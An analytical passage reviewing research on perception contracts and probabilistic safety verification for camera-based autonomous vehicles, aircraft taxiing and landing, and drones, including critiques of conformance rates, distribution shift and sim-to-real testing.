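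For a correct contract, there is a simple relation between the two quantities. Such a contract never accepts an unsafe pair, so its right answers are the pairs it accepts and the unsafe pairs:

accuracy = conformance rate + share of unsafe pairs

Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are unsafe, and the contract rejects all 20 and accepts 70 of the 80 safe ones. Its accuracy is 90 percent, but its conformance rate is only 70 percent. The two rates differ because rejecting an unsafe estimate counts as correct for accuracy but as a violation for the safety theorem.

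The next table shows accuracy on the new drives. A region counts as safe if all its training pairs were safe.

| Regions | Strict invariant, 2 base features | Strict, 4 | Relaxed, 2 | Relaxed, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90.4% | 91.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Other | 90.7% | 53.6% | 79.6% | 88.6% |

The 99.9 percent is a strong result, but even if every 400-pair drive stayed entirely in safe regions, the remaining 0.09 percent would mean about one error in every three drives.

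In the worst setting, the contract misclassified 46.4 percent of the pairs. If the contracts are correct, all of these errors are rejections of harmless estimates. They don't endanger the car, but they limit the conformance rate in these regions to at most 53.6 percent. Astorga and colleagues suggest using the contracts as monitors, since checking an estimate takes only 3 milliseconds. In these regions, the monitor would raise a false alarm for almost half of the images. Under the strict invariant, the regions include states near the lane center, where a well-controlled car spends most of its time.

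The crop-following robot was recorded in 400 simulated runs of 10 seconds each. Accuracy in safe regions was 100 percent with either two or four base features. In the other regions it was 83.3 percent with two and 99.5 percent with four.

In a separate test at a fixed speed, Astorga and colleagues compared trees and balls under the relaxed invariant. They collected training images in a "one-road scenario" and test images in a "three-road scenario", which apparently means three types of road, not three lanes. Average accuracy over the safe regions was 99.9 percent for trees and 96.4 percent for balls. In the other regions, accuracy was 96 to 97 percent for trees and 56.8 percent for balls.

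If the trees came from the main experiment, as their fitting times suggest, only the balls faced new types of road.

The two tests also sample different states. The three-road images came from evenly distributed positions and headings, while the drives covered only the states the controller took the car through. With two base features, accuracy in the other regions was 96.4 percent on the even sample and 79.6 percent on the drives. So a contract can be accurate on evenly distributed states and noticeably less accurate on the states the car reaches, although the two figures may average over regions differently.

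### When the conditions change

A conformance rate applies only to the distribution D that produced the samples. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation because their guarantee requires D to stay the same after deployment.

If no combination of state and conditions becomes more than w times as frequent as in the test, the miss rate can grow by at most a factor of w. For example, a miss rate of 8 percent could rise to 32 percent at an airport where low sun is four times as common as in the simulator's sample. For a condition that never appeared in the test, w is infinite and there is no bound. Li and colleagues' map of permitted light conditions shows a separate conformance rate for each part of the range, so engineers could recompute the average for a particular airport.

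Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested how lighting affects TaxiNet, the network that estimates an airplane's position on a taxiway. They divided a data set from Boeing into bright and dark images. TaxiNet put the heading in the right band for 91.25 percent of the bright images but only 53.87 percent of the dark ones. When the airplane was centered and straight in a dark image, TaxiNet reported it as turned to one side in 621 images and as straight in 499.

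For each lighting condition, they counted how often TaxiNet returned each possible estimate in each true state. They combined these frequencies with the controller and the dynamics into a Markov chain, a model in which the system moves between states with fixed probabilities. The table shows the probability that the airplane strays too far from the center line within 40 steps. The figures are for the worst starting distribution in which the airplane is centered and straight with at least 90 percent probability.

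| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 3.0% |
| bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark throughout | 55.1% |
| drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

An analysis of the undivided data set would produce the figure in the last row. That figure corresponds to a taxiway where the light flickers between day and dusk at every step. It is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one.

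Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when the order of lighting conditions is unknown in advance. They look for a condition on the airplane's starting distribution. If it holds, the airplane fails during any 20-step block, bright or dark, with probability at most ε, and the distribution of surviving airplanes satisfies the condition again. The failure probability after k blocks in any order is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For TaxiNet with both kinds of light, ε = 0.306 works, so the bound after five blocks is 84 percent. In bright light alone, ε = 0.01 works, and the bound after ten blocks is under 10 percent.

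The method of Watson and colleagues gives a failure probability even where a contract is violated and so provides no guarantee. But its Markov chain treats each perception estimate as independent, given the state and lighting. A long shadow across a bright taxiway could cause the same error in many consecutive frames, and the model would treat those errors as independent. Splitting the data by lighting removes only one source of clustered errors. Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse.

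### Testing whether a model still applies

Watson and colleagues treat the measured frequencies as exact. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step method that replaces each frequency with a confidence interval and adds a test for a new environment.

1. Divide the states and the estimates into bins. For each state bin, compute an interval for the probability of each estimate, at a confidence level set by α.
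2. Use a program called a probabilistic model checker to find the lowest probability of success, 1 − β, that any choice of probabilities within the intervals allows.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate 1 − γ, the probability that the new frequencies also lie within the old intervals.

The third, Bayesian step starts from a uniform prior over the possible frequencies in each state bin, updates it with the new counts, draws frequencies from the posterior and measures how many fall inside the intervals.

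Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new environment, but they also include worse cases for the model checker to find, so the guaranteed success rate falls.

In the first case study, a simulated agent without a camera moves toward a waypoint whose position it can only estimate with noise. In four data sets from the original environment, 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78. It was 0 in all ten environments with a constant bias in the estimates. This separated the two groups completely, but only for biases large enough to cut the success rate from 100 percent to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, where engineers would most need the test, because they couldn't establish whether those environments were truly outside the model.

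The second case study is Mountain Car with noisy images. The model guarantees success with a probability of 99.9 percent from some states close to the goal. The reported validation uses 50 new episodes with the same image noise as the training data, so it doesn't test a change in visual conditions.

The guarantee also does not hold jointly across all state bins, because the algorithm, as printed, adjusts α for the number of possible estimates in a state bin but not for the number of state bins. With α = 0.05 and the 1,008 bins in the Mountain Car study, up to 50 bins on average could have an interval that misses the true value. Dividing α by the number of state bins as well would fix this but would widen the intervals.

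The other gap is that the reported γ isn't the confidence level of a safety guarantee. Each state bin has its own confidence, and Peper and colleagues report the median because bins with few data would otherwise dominate. Their theorem covers what they describe as the most conservative method, which takes the minimum. Even the minimum is too optimistic, because the theorem requires the new frequencies to fall within their intervals in every bin at once. The method updates each bin separately, so that probability is the product of all the confidences. If each of the 576 bins in the waypoint study had a confidence of 99 percent, the product would be 0.3 percent. The product is too strict as a measure of danger, because a few frequencies outside their intervals needn't make the system unsafe. The median is still useful for noticing a large change in the environment.

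### Simulated contracts and real cameras

The lane-keeping, crop-following, landing and drone-racing studies fitted their contracts to simulated or rendered images and tested them on images of the same kind. Hsieh and colleagues show real and simulated pictures of corn rows side by side, but their training and test data come from the simulator. Li and colleagues' later study uses Google Earth images of real airports, but these were not taken by a camera on a landing aircraft. None of these studies reports how often a contract fitted in simulation holds for images from a real vehicle's camera. Li and colleagues and Peper and colleagues both list tests on physical systems as future work.

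The closest evidence concerns average errors. *FalconGym* (2025) presents a photorealistic simulator for training drones to fly through gates. It tests perception separately from control by having a controller with access to the true state fly ten laps of each track, in the simulator and in reality. A perception module trained only in the simulator had an average position error of 26 cm in the simulator and 27.3 cm on real flights.

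That is encouraging, but conformance depends more on the large errors than on the average. A module that is always off by 26 cm has the same average error as one that is off by 10 cm in nine images out of ten and by 1.7 m in the tenth. With a contract radius of 30 cm, the first module always conforms and the second fails on one image in ten.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test autonomous vehicles, suggests that simulation is least trustworthy for perception. Participants said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control can still be unsuitable for testing perception. Newer rendering methods still have trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape. One participant pointed out that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer. A contract would therefore need to be tested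 with the version of the network that runs in the vehicle, even if the simulated images were perfect.

Engineers can run such a test with existing methods. They fix the contract, drive or fly with accurate position sensors, and count the estimates inside M(x). Sensor errors make the count uncertain. If the radius is 16 cm and the position sensor could shift the measured distance from the center by up to 2 cm, an estimate that appears to be 15 cm away may lie inside or outside. Counting all such cases first as misses and then as hits gives a lower and an upper limit for the conformance rate.

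### The planned flight tests

In January 2024 Quanta Magazine reported that Boeing planned to use the method that year while landing an experimental airplane. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief technologist for AI, said simulations had already shown better alignment with the runway. The work with Mitra's group was meant to provide guarantees for alignment and for detecting obstacles on the runway. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was already testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier.

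The article appeared before the Boeing flight was due, so it does not report whether the flight took place or what the results were. It also gives no results from the carrier landings. A safe landing would be weak evidence for a contract, since all 30 of Li and colleagues' simulated landings were safe despite hundreds of misses. Testing conformance in flight would require recording the estimate, an independent measurement of the true position, and the light and weather for each image.
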